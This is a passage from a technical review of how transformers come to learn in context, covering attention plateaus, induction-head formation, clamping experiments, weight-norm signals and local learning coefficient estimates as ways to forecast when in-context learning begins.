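A plateau can also arise from the softmax in ordinary attention heads, which linear attention leaves out. An untrained softmax head spreads its attention almost evenly, so a single relevant token in a long context contributes little to the output. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out how long a network takes to learn to attend to that token.

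Their sequences consist of $T$ random tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers. The target is $W^* x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix and $x_T$ is the last token. A simplified attention layer has to learn the matrix and learn to attend only to the last token. Its attention scores are free parameters, one for each position, and don't depend on what the tokens contain. With all weights starting at zero, two numbers describe training:

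- $w$ is the component of the layer's weight matrix along $W^*$, which grows from 0 to about $\sqrt{d}$.
- $\Delta a$ is the difference between the attention score of the last token and that of any other.

Near the start, with $\lambda = 1/(\sqrt{d}\,T)$, the equations are approximately

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w,$$

and their solution is

$$w = \sinh(\lambda t), \qquad \Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1.$$

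At first, $w$ grows in proportion to $t$ and $\Delta a$ in proportion to $t^2$. The weight matrix moves first because attention gets no gradient until the matrix has started to align with $W^*$. (The output also grew before attention in several of the induction models.)

For 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, a numerical solution of the full equations gives approximately these values, with the loss as a percentage of its starting value:

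| Time $t$ | $w$ | Attention to the last token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 2,650 | 0.67 | 0.25% | 99.96% |
| 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| 5,100 | 2.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 5,300 | 4.0 | 59% | 50% |

Halfway to the drop, $w$ has reached about 8% of its final value, while attention has risen by only a twentieth of a percentage point. A line through $\log w$ at that point would date the drop at about 8,400, more than half as late again as the true date. The growth is neither exponential nor like that of three equal weights, because $w$ starts at zero and the softmax speeds up the last stage. When $d$ is large, the remaining time is instead approximately

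$$\sqrt{d}\,T\int_w^\infty e^{-x^2/2}\,dx.$$

At $w = 0.67$ this gives about 2,600, close to the true value of 2,650. But every run starts from the same point, as in the three-parameter induction model of the previous section, so $\sqrt{d}\,T$ alone determines when onset occurs.

Zucchet and colleagues derived their own estimate from the early equations. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is

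$$T_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\ln\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right).$$

This correctly implies that longer sequences and larger inputs prolong the plateau. As a date it is much too late, since it puts the halving of the loss at about 17,000 in the example above. The early equations treat attention as a linear function of the score, although it actually grows exponentially. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to simulations of the simplified layer is more accurate:

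$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\,T^{0.99}\,B^{-0.99}\,d^{0.49}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of times the relevant token appears in the context. For the same example, with $B = 1$, the law gives about 5,600.

Repetition across training sequences also shortens the plateau. If one special token takes the relevant position with probability $p$, the theoretical plateau length shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$. With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, the plateau is about a quarter as long. The layer first learns the part of $W^*$ that applies to the special token, which increases attention to the right position and speeds up learning of the rest. A forecaster would have to track the two parts separately because they grow at different times.

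### From the simplified layer to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a version of the task in which the relevant position varied and a marker identified it. The plateau and the abrupt drop remained, but the exponents changed:

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.76\,d^{1.29}\,T^{0.80}\,B^{-0.80}.$$

When $d$ doubles, the plateau becomes about 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.4 times in the simplified layer. The theory therefore predicts which changes to the data delay the drop, but not by how much.

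They also tested a task that needs an induction head. The context contains pairs of tokens, and the network has to recall the partner of a repeated token. They defined onset as an accuracy of 5%, and found that its date grew as

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait almost five times as long. (In the three-parameter induction model, it becomes four times as long.) The two attention layers learned their patterns at the same time, in a single transition. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that each layer adds to the exponent because each has to learn a sparse pattern, but they leave this untested.

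Repeating the queried token within the context made the onset come up to four times earlier. Too much repetition, however, taught the network to choose the most frequent partner, a strategy that fails when nothing repeats. The training loss can then leave its plateau early even though the network hasn't learned the general skill. In that case, a weight measure that correctly predicted the end of the plateau would falsely predict in-context learning.

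### Optimisers and weight decay

All the growth laws so far assume gradient flow, but most transformers train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the extreme case, every step has the same size $\eta$ and the weights grow linearly. A forecaster who extrapolates $\log w$ would then predict too early a date. With two equal weights of 0.1, the predicted wait is $0.23/\eta$ and the actual wait is $0.61/\eta$.

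In practice, the growth law under Adam depends on gradient noise. If random variation between batches dominates the gradient, Adam divides a growing signal by a roughly constant noise level, and the growth is again close to exponential. Zucchet and colleagues found that replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent substantially delayed the drop in their transformer's loss and made the delay more sensitive to task difficulty. A law fitted to runs with one optimiser is therefore unlikely to hold for another.

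The optimiser can even change the number of loss drops. Muon, a recent optimiser, gives all directions in a weight matrix updates of similar size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that under an idealised version of Muon, linear attention with separate keys and queries learns all its heads at the same time, rather than one after another as it does under ordinary gradient flow.

Weight decay subtracts a fraction $\delta$ of each weight per unit of time. In the three-weight model, the early equation becomes

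$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2 - \delta w.$$

With weights that start at 0.01 and weight decay $\delta = 0.005$, the plateau lasts about 138 units instead of 99. With $\delta = 0.02$, the weights shrink towards zero and the loss never drops. In the two-weight model, decay slows the exponential growth, but the weights still grow from any starting size as long as $\delta$ is below 1. The straight lines through $\log w$ and $1/w$ both need correcting for decay. Because decay acts on every weight, the total norm of a network can fall on a plateau while the few weights that matter are growing.

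### Why a total norm can mislead

The norm of all the weights in the network, or in one layer, would be the simplest indicator, but it can barely change while a head's weights are growing. In Zhang and colleagues' four-dimensional example, the first head's weights have a combined norm of about 2.27 after the first drop in loss. If the second head's weights then grow tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, the combined norm of both heads rises by only 0.3%. By the three-factor law, this growth takes about 90% of the time that the second head needs to escape the plateau when its weights start at 0.01.

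The choice of matrices included in the norm also matters. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention trained from small initial weights of size $\varepsilon$. The network escapes its first plateau after a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, when two of its weight matrices grow along a single direction. The query and key weights remain of order $\varepsilon$ throughout this stage, so their norms would not help forecast the escape.

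*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar sequence for a task where the network recalls tokens from a noisy context. The feed-forward weights learn the noise first and the value weights develop next, while attention is still close to uniform. In this task, a rise in the norm of the feed-forward weights would be a sign of learning unrelated to the context.

Layer normalisation also makes weight norms harder to interpret, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer. If all the weights that write to the stream double, later layers still receive the same input. The absolute size of a head's output therefore means little, and its ratio to the rest of the stream is a better measure. Larger key and query weights do make attention sharper in the common design that normalises the stream just before attention, because their input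 has a fixed scale.

The separate norms of the key and query weights are ambiguous. Doubling every key weight and halving every query weight changes both norms, but it doesn't change the product of the two matrices, $W_{QK}$, or the attention pattern.

### Norms measured during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured the norms of the residual stream, not the weights, in a trained transformer. Their one-layer network received 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They trained it with Adam, without weight decay, on new sequences at every step.

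Early in training, the norm of the residual stream after the attention layer grew rapidly, while the norm before the layer stayed nearly constant. The network's outputs collapsed during this growth. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of them matched the next output, and the vectors at different output positions became almost parallel. The norm was rising well before the network could solve the task, and its growth reflected this collapse at least as much as any progress towards the solution.

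The share of attention that went to the positions needed for each sum was a more informative measure. Gopalani and Hu found that it rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, although the loss was barely falling. Multiplying attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start of training made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau.

They also held some of the weights from a finished network fixed and retrained the rest. When they fixed the final embeddings, keys and queries, the loss had no significant plateau. When they fixed the final feed-forward weights instead, a long plateau remained. So in this task, the growth to watch was in the weights that control attention. Because the task was arithmetic, the experiment doesn't establish how far such growth would precede the onset of in-context learning.

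### Projected norms

A projected norm measures only the part of a weight matrix $W$ that lies along a chosen pattern $R$:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{ij} W_{ij} R_{ij}}{\lVert R \rVert_F}.$$

Zucchet and colleagues' $w$ is a projected norm with $R = W^*$. For Zhang and colleagues' merged matrices, the right choice early in training is $R = \Lambda^2$, which researchers can calculate from the training data before the first step. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the merged matrices aligned with $\Lambda^2$ during the plateau, before their total norm changed much.

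For separate keys and queries, the natural directions to measure along are the principal directions of the inputs. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this for one initialization based on the identity matrix. From there, linear attention only rescales the inputs along fixed principal directions, so the sizes along those directions fully describe its training. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) makes a similar reduction for softmax attention on regression tasks and tracks the spectra of the attention and output weights.

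In the 19-number model of an induction head, the projected norm can grow much more than the norm of the whole matrix. With vectors of dimension 32, the second-layer matrix has 16,384 entries, but the matching strength $\beta$ appears in only 32 of them. Suppose the entries start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. When $\beta$ reaches 0.1, the norm of the whole matrix has risen by about 2%, while the average of the 32 relevant entries, which is the projected norm up to a constant factor, is 28 times its typical starting size.

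*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also shows how to calculate such quantities in a more standard attention-only transformer. If $p_j$ is the vector that encodes position $j$, then the first layer's score for attending to the previous position is

$$(W_K\, p_{j-1}) \cdot (W_Q\, p_j).$$

The average over all positions $j$ measures previous-token attention from the weights alone, and similar products measure the strength of matching and of the output.

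These projections avoid most of the problems of a total norm. They ignore irrelevant directions, and because they use the product of keys and queries, they don't change when one grows and the other shrinks to compensate. In networks with layer normalisation, the weights must also include its trained scaling factors. Adam and weight decay still affect the growth law, so it has to be estimated from earlier runs with the same settings.

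The remaining difficulty is choosing the pattern. The formula for the first layer requires a separate vector for each position, but Pythia and many other language models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The first measure would therefore need a different form in those models.

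## Attention patterns and head composition in trained transformers

Language models start from random weights and learn from ordinary text, so their induction circuits may not form in the order that solvable models predict. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model and saved checkpoints often enough to show roughly when each part of the circuit began to form.

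### Timeline of a small language model

The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and 3,355,016 parameters. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, about a tenth of GPT-2's, so its tokenizer splits many ordinary words into pieces. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each step used 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 5 billion tokens.

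This run avoids two weaknesses of the small-model experiments by Olsson and colleagues. The learning rate was constant, so a warm-up can't explain the timing of the onset. Most of the analysis also used checkpoints taken every 100 steps (10 million tokens), compared with about every 50 million tokens in the earlier work.

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run into five stages at points where another measure, the local learning coefficient, briefly stopped changing. By step 900, the model had learned which token usually follows the current one, and its predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible for that strategy. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens (3-grams and 4-grams). Most of its in-context learning developed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, or 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens into training. This overlaps with the range for Olsson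 and colleagues' smallest models, 1 to 3 billion tokens.

They followed four measures of the induction circuit and its effect:

- The previous-token score is a head's average attention from the last token of a random sequence to the token before it, over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens.
- The prefix-matching score comes from 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens in which one token appears twice. The paper describes it as attention to the earlier copy of that token, although an induction head should attend to the token after the copy, so the description may contain a slip.
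- The ICL score compares the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, with the sign reversed.
- K-composition follows the formula of Elhage and colleagues, but without subtracting the value expected by chance.

The missing subtraction matters because K-composition is not zero for unrelated heads. If the earlier head writes in directions that have nothing to do with those the later head reads, the score in a residual stream of $d$ numbers is about

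$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{256}} \approx 0.06.$$

The scale of the published plots ends at about 0.2, so chance accounts for a sizeable part of the range.

In the finished model, two first-layer heads attend to the previous token and two second-layer heads are induction heads. The table gives the approximate step at which each signal began to rise.

| Signal | Step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
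| K-composition between the later induction heads and first-layer heads | 900 to 2,000 | 90 to 200 million |
| Previous-token attention in some other first-layer heads | Between 900 and 6,500 | 90 to 670 million |
| Previous-token attention in the two heads of the final circuit | 6,500 | 670 million |
| Prefix matching in the two induction heads | 8,500 | 870 million |
| ICL score | 8,500 | 870 million |

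The step at which K-composition began is uncertain. Hoogland and colleagues place it near the beginning of the second stage, which would be soon after step 900. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same run in *Embryology of a Language Model* and put the start at about step 2,000, citing earlier work on the pairs of heads in the final circuit. They describe a gradual rise that became steeper at around step 8,500.

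If the onset is at step 8,500, K-composition began to rise at least 6,500 steps (about 670 million tokens) before it. Previous-token attention in the circuit heads began to rise at step 6,500, which is 2,000 steps (about 200 million tokens) before the onset. The lead time of an alarm could differ from these gaps, because the signal would cross the alarm's threshold some time after it began to rise, and an onset defined by a threshold on the ICL score would also come after step 8,500. Steps 6,500 and 8,500 are stage boundaries taken from the learning coefficient, so each signal may have started to move somewhat earlier or later.

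Wang and colleagues found another quantity that began to change at about step 2,000. They applied many small random changes to the weights and measured the covariance between the effect of changing one head on the overall loss and the effect on particular predictions. They call the negative of this covariance a susceptibility. For repeated pairs of tokens that rarely occur together in ordinary text, the average susceptibility was small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rose, slowly at first and much faster some time before step 10,000. Researchers can calculate it without knowing which heads will form the circuit, but they must decide in advance to look at repeated pairs. Wang and colleagues saw a similar overall pattern of development in three other seeds.

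The order in the table broadly agrees with the solvable models in which matching develops before previous-token attention, since K-composition is the closest counterpart of the matching weight. But the loss did not plateau here. It fell by 1.22 nats between steps 900 and 6,500, while the model was learning n-grams and K-composition was already rising. The early composition was hidden because it could not be inferred from this general improvement in the loss.

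### Signals that also appear without induction

Attending to the previous token helps a model predict ordinary text even without an induction head. For example, this model's small vocabulary splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux", so knowing that "L" came before "in" helps to predict "ux". This is probably why some first-layer heads began to attend to the previous token in the second stage, long before the two heads of the final circuit did. Most language models have larger vocabularies that store more words as single tokens, so this early rise in previous-token attention might be weaker in them.

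An alarm based on the highest previous-token score across all heads could therefore go off in the second stage because of heads that never join the circuit. Tracking only the two circuit heads would avoid this, but Hoogland and colleagues identified them in hindsight from their composition scores, so a forecaster at step 2,000 would not know which heads to track.

One-layer models are a natural test for false alarms. They can't form an ordinary induction circuit, and Olsson and colleagues found that they gain little in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer version of their model with 3,091,336 parameters. Three changes occurred at step 900, the same checkpoint as in the two-layer model:

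- Its predictions came closest to those based only on the current token.
- It began to use the positions of tokens. Before then, setting the position vectors to zero made almost no difference to the loss.
- Its predictions of common n-grams began to improve suddenly.

None of these changes can distinguish a model that will acquire much in-context learning from one that won't. The published results do not include previous-token scores for the one-layer model, but it learned the same kinds of n-grams as the two-layer model, so at least one of its heads may well attend to the previous token. If so, a previous-token score threshold low enough to catch the early rise in the two-layer model would produce a false alarm in the one-layer model.

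A head also needs positional information to attend to the previous token. In the two-layer model, the position vectors gradually moved close to a line, and by step 6,400 a single direction accounted for 94% of their variance. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens. The arrangement prepares the model for n-grams at least as much as for induction.

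K-composition needs a different control, because a one-layer model has no second layer to read from the first. In the two-layer model, the heads that later became induction heads began to compose with several first-layer heads, including one that did not end up in the circuit. Their composition with the heads outside the circuit later fell. The early rise may therefore mean only that the second layer had started to read from the first. Olsson and colleagues considered a similar common cause for the phase change itself.

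The two-layer models of Aoyama and colleagues with very short contexts would be a suitable control, because they never form induction heads.

Researchers could make the signal more specific by multiplying the K-composition of each pair of heads by the earlier head's previous-token attention. This would give a low score to pairs whose earlier head attends to the previous token but has output that the later head doesn't read, and to pairs that compose strongly but whose earlier head attends mostly to other tokens. It might also shorten the warning. In the two-layer model, the product for the circuit heads would probably stay low until previous-token attention rose at about step 6,500, giving 2,000 steps of warning before the onset instead of 6,500.

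A clear previous-token head can also form too late to forecast the onset of in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues trained another transformer, with about 52,000 parameters, on linear regression, where it had to infer a linear rule from a few examples in its context. In-context learning emerged in the first half of a stage that lasted from step 1,000 to step 40,000. Several heads, including one that attends to the previous token, settled into fixed attention patterns only near the end of that stage.

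### Smeared keys

These timelines show only which signals came first. To find out whether a signal affects the date of the onset, researchers have to change it and see whether the onset moves. Olsson and colleagues did this by giving every head direct access to the token before each position. Instead of the usual key $k_j$ at position $j$, each head uses what they call a smeared key,

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

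where $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each head and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1.

When $\sigma(\alpha) = 0$, each position uses the key of the previous token. In the sequence A B … A, the key at B is then the key of A. A head at the second A can attend to B because its query matches that key, and it still copies B because the values have not changed. One head in one layer can therefore perform the same function as the whole induction circuit.

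With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. The need for information about the previous token therefore delays the onset in ordinary models, at least small ones. Olsson and colleagues caution against strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute to in-context learning.

An ordinary network has to attend to the previous token, write a trace of it to the residual stream, and learn to read that trace in a later layer. Smeared keys make all three steps unnecessary, so the result doesn't show which one caused the delay. A monitor that tracks only the attention pattern could therefore be tracking a step that has little effect on when in-context learning begins.

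### Clamping parts of the circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Aaditya Singh and colleagues, separates these parts with a method called clamping. At every training step, the researchers overwrite some of the network's activations with ideal values, while the remaining parts learn as usual. If the loss still plateaus and then drops abruptly, the parts left to learn must interact with each other.

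The model with three multiplied weights shows why. When all three start at 0.01, their product reaches one half at about $t = 99$. Fixing one weight at its final value of 1 brings this forward to $t = 4.6$, with a shorter plateau. Fixing two brings it forward to about $t = 0.7$. The last weight, $a$, then follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1 - a,$$

so the loss falls exponentially from the first step. Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with three vectors and found the same pattern. A part of the circuit that learns smoothly when the others are in place is a simple unit, while one that still has a plateau contains smaller interacting parts.

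"What needs to go right for an induction head?" trains a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The model receives two images of handwritten characters with random labels, then has to label a third image from one of the two classes. In the clamping experiments, only one second-layer head is left active, and the model still learns the task with an abrupt drop in loss. The circuit has to attend to the previous token, copy that token into the residual stream, match it with the current image, and copy the correct label to the output.

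| Clamped throughout training | Left to learn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Copying in layer 1, matching, output | Similar to normal training |
| Attention and copying in layer 1 | Matching, output | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Output | Layer 1, matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
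| Layer 1 and output | Matching | Close to exponential |
| Layer 1 and matching | Output | Smooth and exponential |

Singh and colleagues identified three interacting subcircuits. The first, in layer 1, attends to the previous token and copies it; the second performs matching; and the third copies the label to the output. Other researchers had usually focused on the first two and assumed that output copying was easy to learn.

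Previous-token attention alone made surprisingly little difference. Singh and colleagues clamped one first-layer head to a perfect previous-token pattern from the first training step, and the loss curve kept a similar shape. Clamping other combinations of heads moved the drop in loss only slightly earlier or later. Clamping all eight first-layer heads severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with output copying.

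The simplified induction model of Muşat and colleagues gives a very different prediction. With 16 pairs in the context, the loss halves at about $t = 625$. When the same equations are solved with previous-token attention set to 100% from the start, it halves at about $t = 26$. In that model, the first layer automatically writes whatever it attends to into a separate part of the residual stream, where the second layer can match it. The transformer of Singh and colleagues still had to learn how to write the item and how to read it, even with a perfect attention pattern.

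How a network writes and reads this information also depends on its starting weights. Singh and colleagues trained a new second layer on top of a finished first layer, and learning was much faster when the first layer came from a run with the same random seed. This is why they clamped activations rather than weights. For the same reason, a forecaster can't measure progress simply by comparing a model's weights with those of a finished model from another seed. K-composition avoids this problem because it measures how well two heads in the same network fit together.

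### Which subcircuit causes the delay

Which part of the circuit delays the onset depends on the data. Singh and colleagues trained networks on data with more character classes or more possible labels, and both changes delayed the drop in loss. To find out why, they clamped two subcircuits at a time and measured how quickly the third learned. More classes slowed matching but not output copying, presumably because the network had to tell more characters apart, while more labels slowed output copying but not matching.

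Previous-token attention wouldn't directly measure either source of delay. For example, if researchers increased the number of labels, an alarm based on a matching threshold could go off at the usual time even though in-context learning emerged much later.

Each subcircuit learned much faster alone than the whole circuit did. Singh and colleagues suggest that short clamped runs could therefore show how a change in the data would affect the full network, without waiting for in-context learning to emerge. The forecast would come before training the full network rather than during it. A clamped iteration takes about three times as much computation as evaluating a measure on a checkpoint, so the method saves computation only if the subcircuits learn quickly enough. Researchers also need to know the circuit in advance to clamp it.

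Clamping was compared with a measure that uses only checkpoints from an ordinary training run. At each checkpoint, an attention pattern was replaced with the ideal one and the loss was calculated, without letting the change influence training. When the induction head's pattern was replaced, only output copying could still cause errors. The loss with the ideal induction pattern fell sooner than the loss with a perfect previous-token pattern, so output copying was ready before the rest of the circuit.

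That agrees with the solvable models in which the output develops first, and it could serve as an early signal. A forecaster can compute it from a single checkpoint because the ideal pattern follows from the task. However, both losses dropped abruptly during ordinary training. Clamping was needed to show that output copying is a simple unit, while the other loss combines several parts.

Tracking a single head may also mislead. In the full network, all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads, and three first-layer heads supplied them with information about previous tokens. Removing the strongest induction head after training lowered accuracy by only about 1%. One second-layer head was enough to solve the task, but the network learned faster with all eight.

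The heads also developed in a different order when trained together than when each trained alone. The strongest head was the fastest in both cases, but the next to emerge in the full network was one of the slowest by itself, perhaps because the strongest head had already made the rest of the circuit useful. A head's early progress therefore doesn't reliably predict its later growth when other heads are developing at the same time.

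### Measuring progress towards a known attention pattern

Researchers can measure attention more directly when the task determines where a head should look. In the arithmetic task of Gopalani and Hu, for example, the network should attend to $x_3$ and $x_4$ to calculate $x_3 + x_4$. Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and let $\Omega$ contain the pairs of positions needed for the correct answers. Gopalani and Hu's attention progress measure (APM) is the share of all attention that goes to those pairs:

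$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{\Omega} |a_{ij}|}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}} |a_{ij}|}.$$

The absolute values are needed because the network uses linear attention, whose weights can be negative. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention to rule out the small gradients of softmax as the cause of the plateau, though they saw similar behaviour with softmax.

The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training. It began rising on the plateau, so it meets the basic requirement of changing before in-context learning does. It can also be computed without a finished model, because the task determines $\Omega$. $\Omega$ is harder to define for a language model, where the useful positions change from one text to another. Repeated random sequences avoid this problem, but the equivalent measure is then the prefix-matching score, which rose at the same time as in-context learning in the run by Hoogland and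 colleagues.

Gopalani and Hu found that strengthening attention at the correct positions made the loss drop earlier, and weakening it made the loss drop later. Multiplying this attention by 10 still helped when they started only at step 25, 50 or 75.

Their runs with weights from a trained network also suggest that the plateau depends on attention. Supplying the final attention pattern removed the plateau, and supplying the attention layer's value and output weights as well sped up learning slightly more. The plateau remained when they supplied only the final MLP weights, or only the final embeddings and output layer.

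The attention pattern is clearly the main bottleneck in this task. This is consistent with the weak effect of previous-token attention in Singh and colleagues' network, because the two patterns have different roles. In the sum task, the pattern brings the needed numbers directly to the position where the network produces its answer. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head only prepares information for a later head, which still has to learn to use it.

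### Bottlenecks and forecasts

A part of the network is a bottleneck if supplying it ready-made would make in-context learning start earlier. By this test, all three subcircuits in the character-labelling task are bottlenecks, including the first layer's attention and copying combined, but the previous-token attention pattern alone is not much of one. In the language model, early previous-token attention in heads outside the final circuit seems mainly to accompany n-gram learning. In Reddy's task, the transition still occurred without extra label attention, so that attention also only accompanied the transition.

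K-composition is harder to classify. A later head has to read what the previous-token head wrote, so the standard circuit needs some K-composition, and smeared keys brought the onset forward partly by removing this need. But none of these experiments changed K-composition alone. K-composition also rose early in heads that did not join the circuit, so at least some of that rise was unnecessary. The prefix-matching score is a coincident indicator in the language model because it describes the finished attention pattern and changed together with the ICL score.

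Even a true bottleneck can be a poor forecast, because the onset depends on the other parts too. In the three-weight model, the early growth of the weights follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = ac, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = ab.$$

Suppose that researchers measure $a = 0.02$. If $b$ and $c$ are also 0.02, the product $abc$ reaches one half about 49 time units later. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.04, it takes about 29. The weight $a$ is a bottleneck with the same value in both runs, but the remaining time differs by 20 units. Predicting the time accurately would require measuring all three parts and knowing how they interact.

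A bottleneck may also become visible too late. Because it develops last, it strongly influences the onset, but its clearest change also comes close to the onset. An accompanying signal can give more warning if it reliably comes before the onset under the training conditions in question. Singh and colleagues criticise ordinary progress measures because they show only correlations. That is a serious problem for explaining why the onset occurs, but a forecast needs only a reliable correlation.

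None of these experiments tests how reliably K-composition forecasts the onset of in-context learning. Interventions compare an altered run with an ordinary one, whereas a forecaster has to distinguish ordinary runs with earlier onsets from those with later ones. Hoogland and colleagues' detailed timeline comes from one run, so it can't show whether K-composition rises earlier in runs with earlier onsets. They found similar stages in five runs with different random seeds. If the onset times were also similar, their average would already be a good prediction for a new run with the same settings. K-composition would then need to be tested on runs with different batch sizes, context lengths or data, where the onset varies more.

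## Learning-coefficient and curvature changes before the onset

Researchers can use previous-token attention and K-composition to forecast in-context learning only if they already know which circuit to look for. They don't need that knowledge to use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, or the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order.

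### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

A loss landscape is degenerate where some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the LLC as a measure of this for neural networks. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss $\ell$, averaged over all possible data, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

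$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC and $c$ and $m$ are constants. In simple cases $m = 1$, and halving $\epsilon$ then divides the volume by $2^\lambda$.

For a single weight with $\ell = w^2$, the loss is at most $\epsilon$ between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This interval has volume $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. For $\ell = w^4$, the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. Contributions from separate weights add, so an ordinary quadratic minimum in $d$ dimensions has an LLC of $d/2$.

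The LLC does not measure steepness. For example, $100w^2$ is much steeper than $w^2$, but both have an LLC of 1/2 because the extra steepness changes only the constant $c$.

### The sampling estimator

With millions of weights, researchers can't calculate the volume directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near $w^*$ and compare their loss with the loss at $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

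The sampled weights follow the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\ell_n(w^*)$ is the loss of the checkpoint on $n$ samples of data.
- $\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]$ is the average loss of the sampled weights on the same data.
- $n\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss.
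- $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sampling pulls the weights back towards $w^*$.

If the landscape is very degenerate, many nearby weights have a low loss, so the difference in brackets is small.

The formula gives the right answer for $\ell = aw^2$ when $\gamma = 0$. The sampled $w$ is then normally distributed with variance $1/(2n\beta a)$, its average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, and the estimate is 1/2 for any $a$. With a positive $\gamma$, the estimate becomes

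$$\frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a + \gamma}.$$

For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues used $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$. With these settings, a direction with $a = 2.3$ contributes 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2, and flatter directions contribute less. The estimate therefore depends partly on steepness, although the LLC itself doesn't.

The sampling method, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, so one estimate takes about as much compute as 4,000 training steps. The estimates for the whole two-layer run took around 200 GPU-hours.

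### Estimates during training

The definition assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but a model in the middle of training is not at one. Its loss is still falling, so the sampling may drift towards better weights and produce a negative estimate. A larger $\gamma$ prevents this by keeping the samples closer to the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a large enough $\gamma$, but they regard why this works as an open theoretical problem. They suggest that the estimator may in effect measure the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the current weights.

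*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull towards the checkpoint ad hoc and notes that the sampling can take many passes through the data to settle. It proposes another measure of local volume that needs fewer samples and also applies far from a minimum.

Researchers can check the estimator only on networks with a known LLC. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark of such networks, but no one knows the true value for a transformer language model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say they can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate, though they have reason to believe the estimates are in the right order.

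The published estimates for the two-layer language model are on the order of 100. At $n\beta = 21.7$, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 4.6 nats higher than the checkpoint's, which is slightly more than the model's total improvement over its five stages of training. The samples therefore cover a much wider region than the one in the definition, which takes the limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

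### The trade-off between loss and degeneracy

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect sudden changes in the LLC. In Bayesian inference, each region of weights has a free energy, and regions with a lower free energy are more probable. For large $n$ it is approximately

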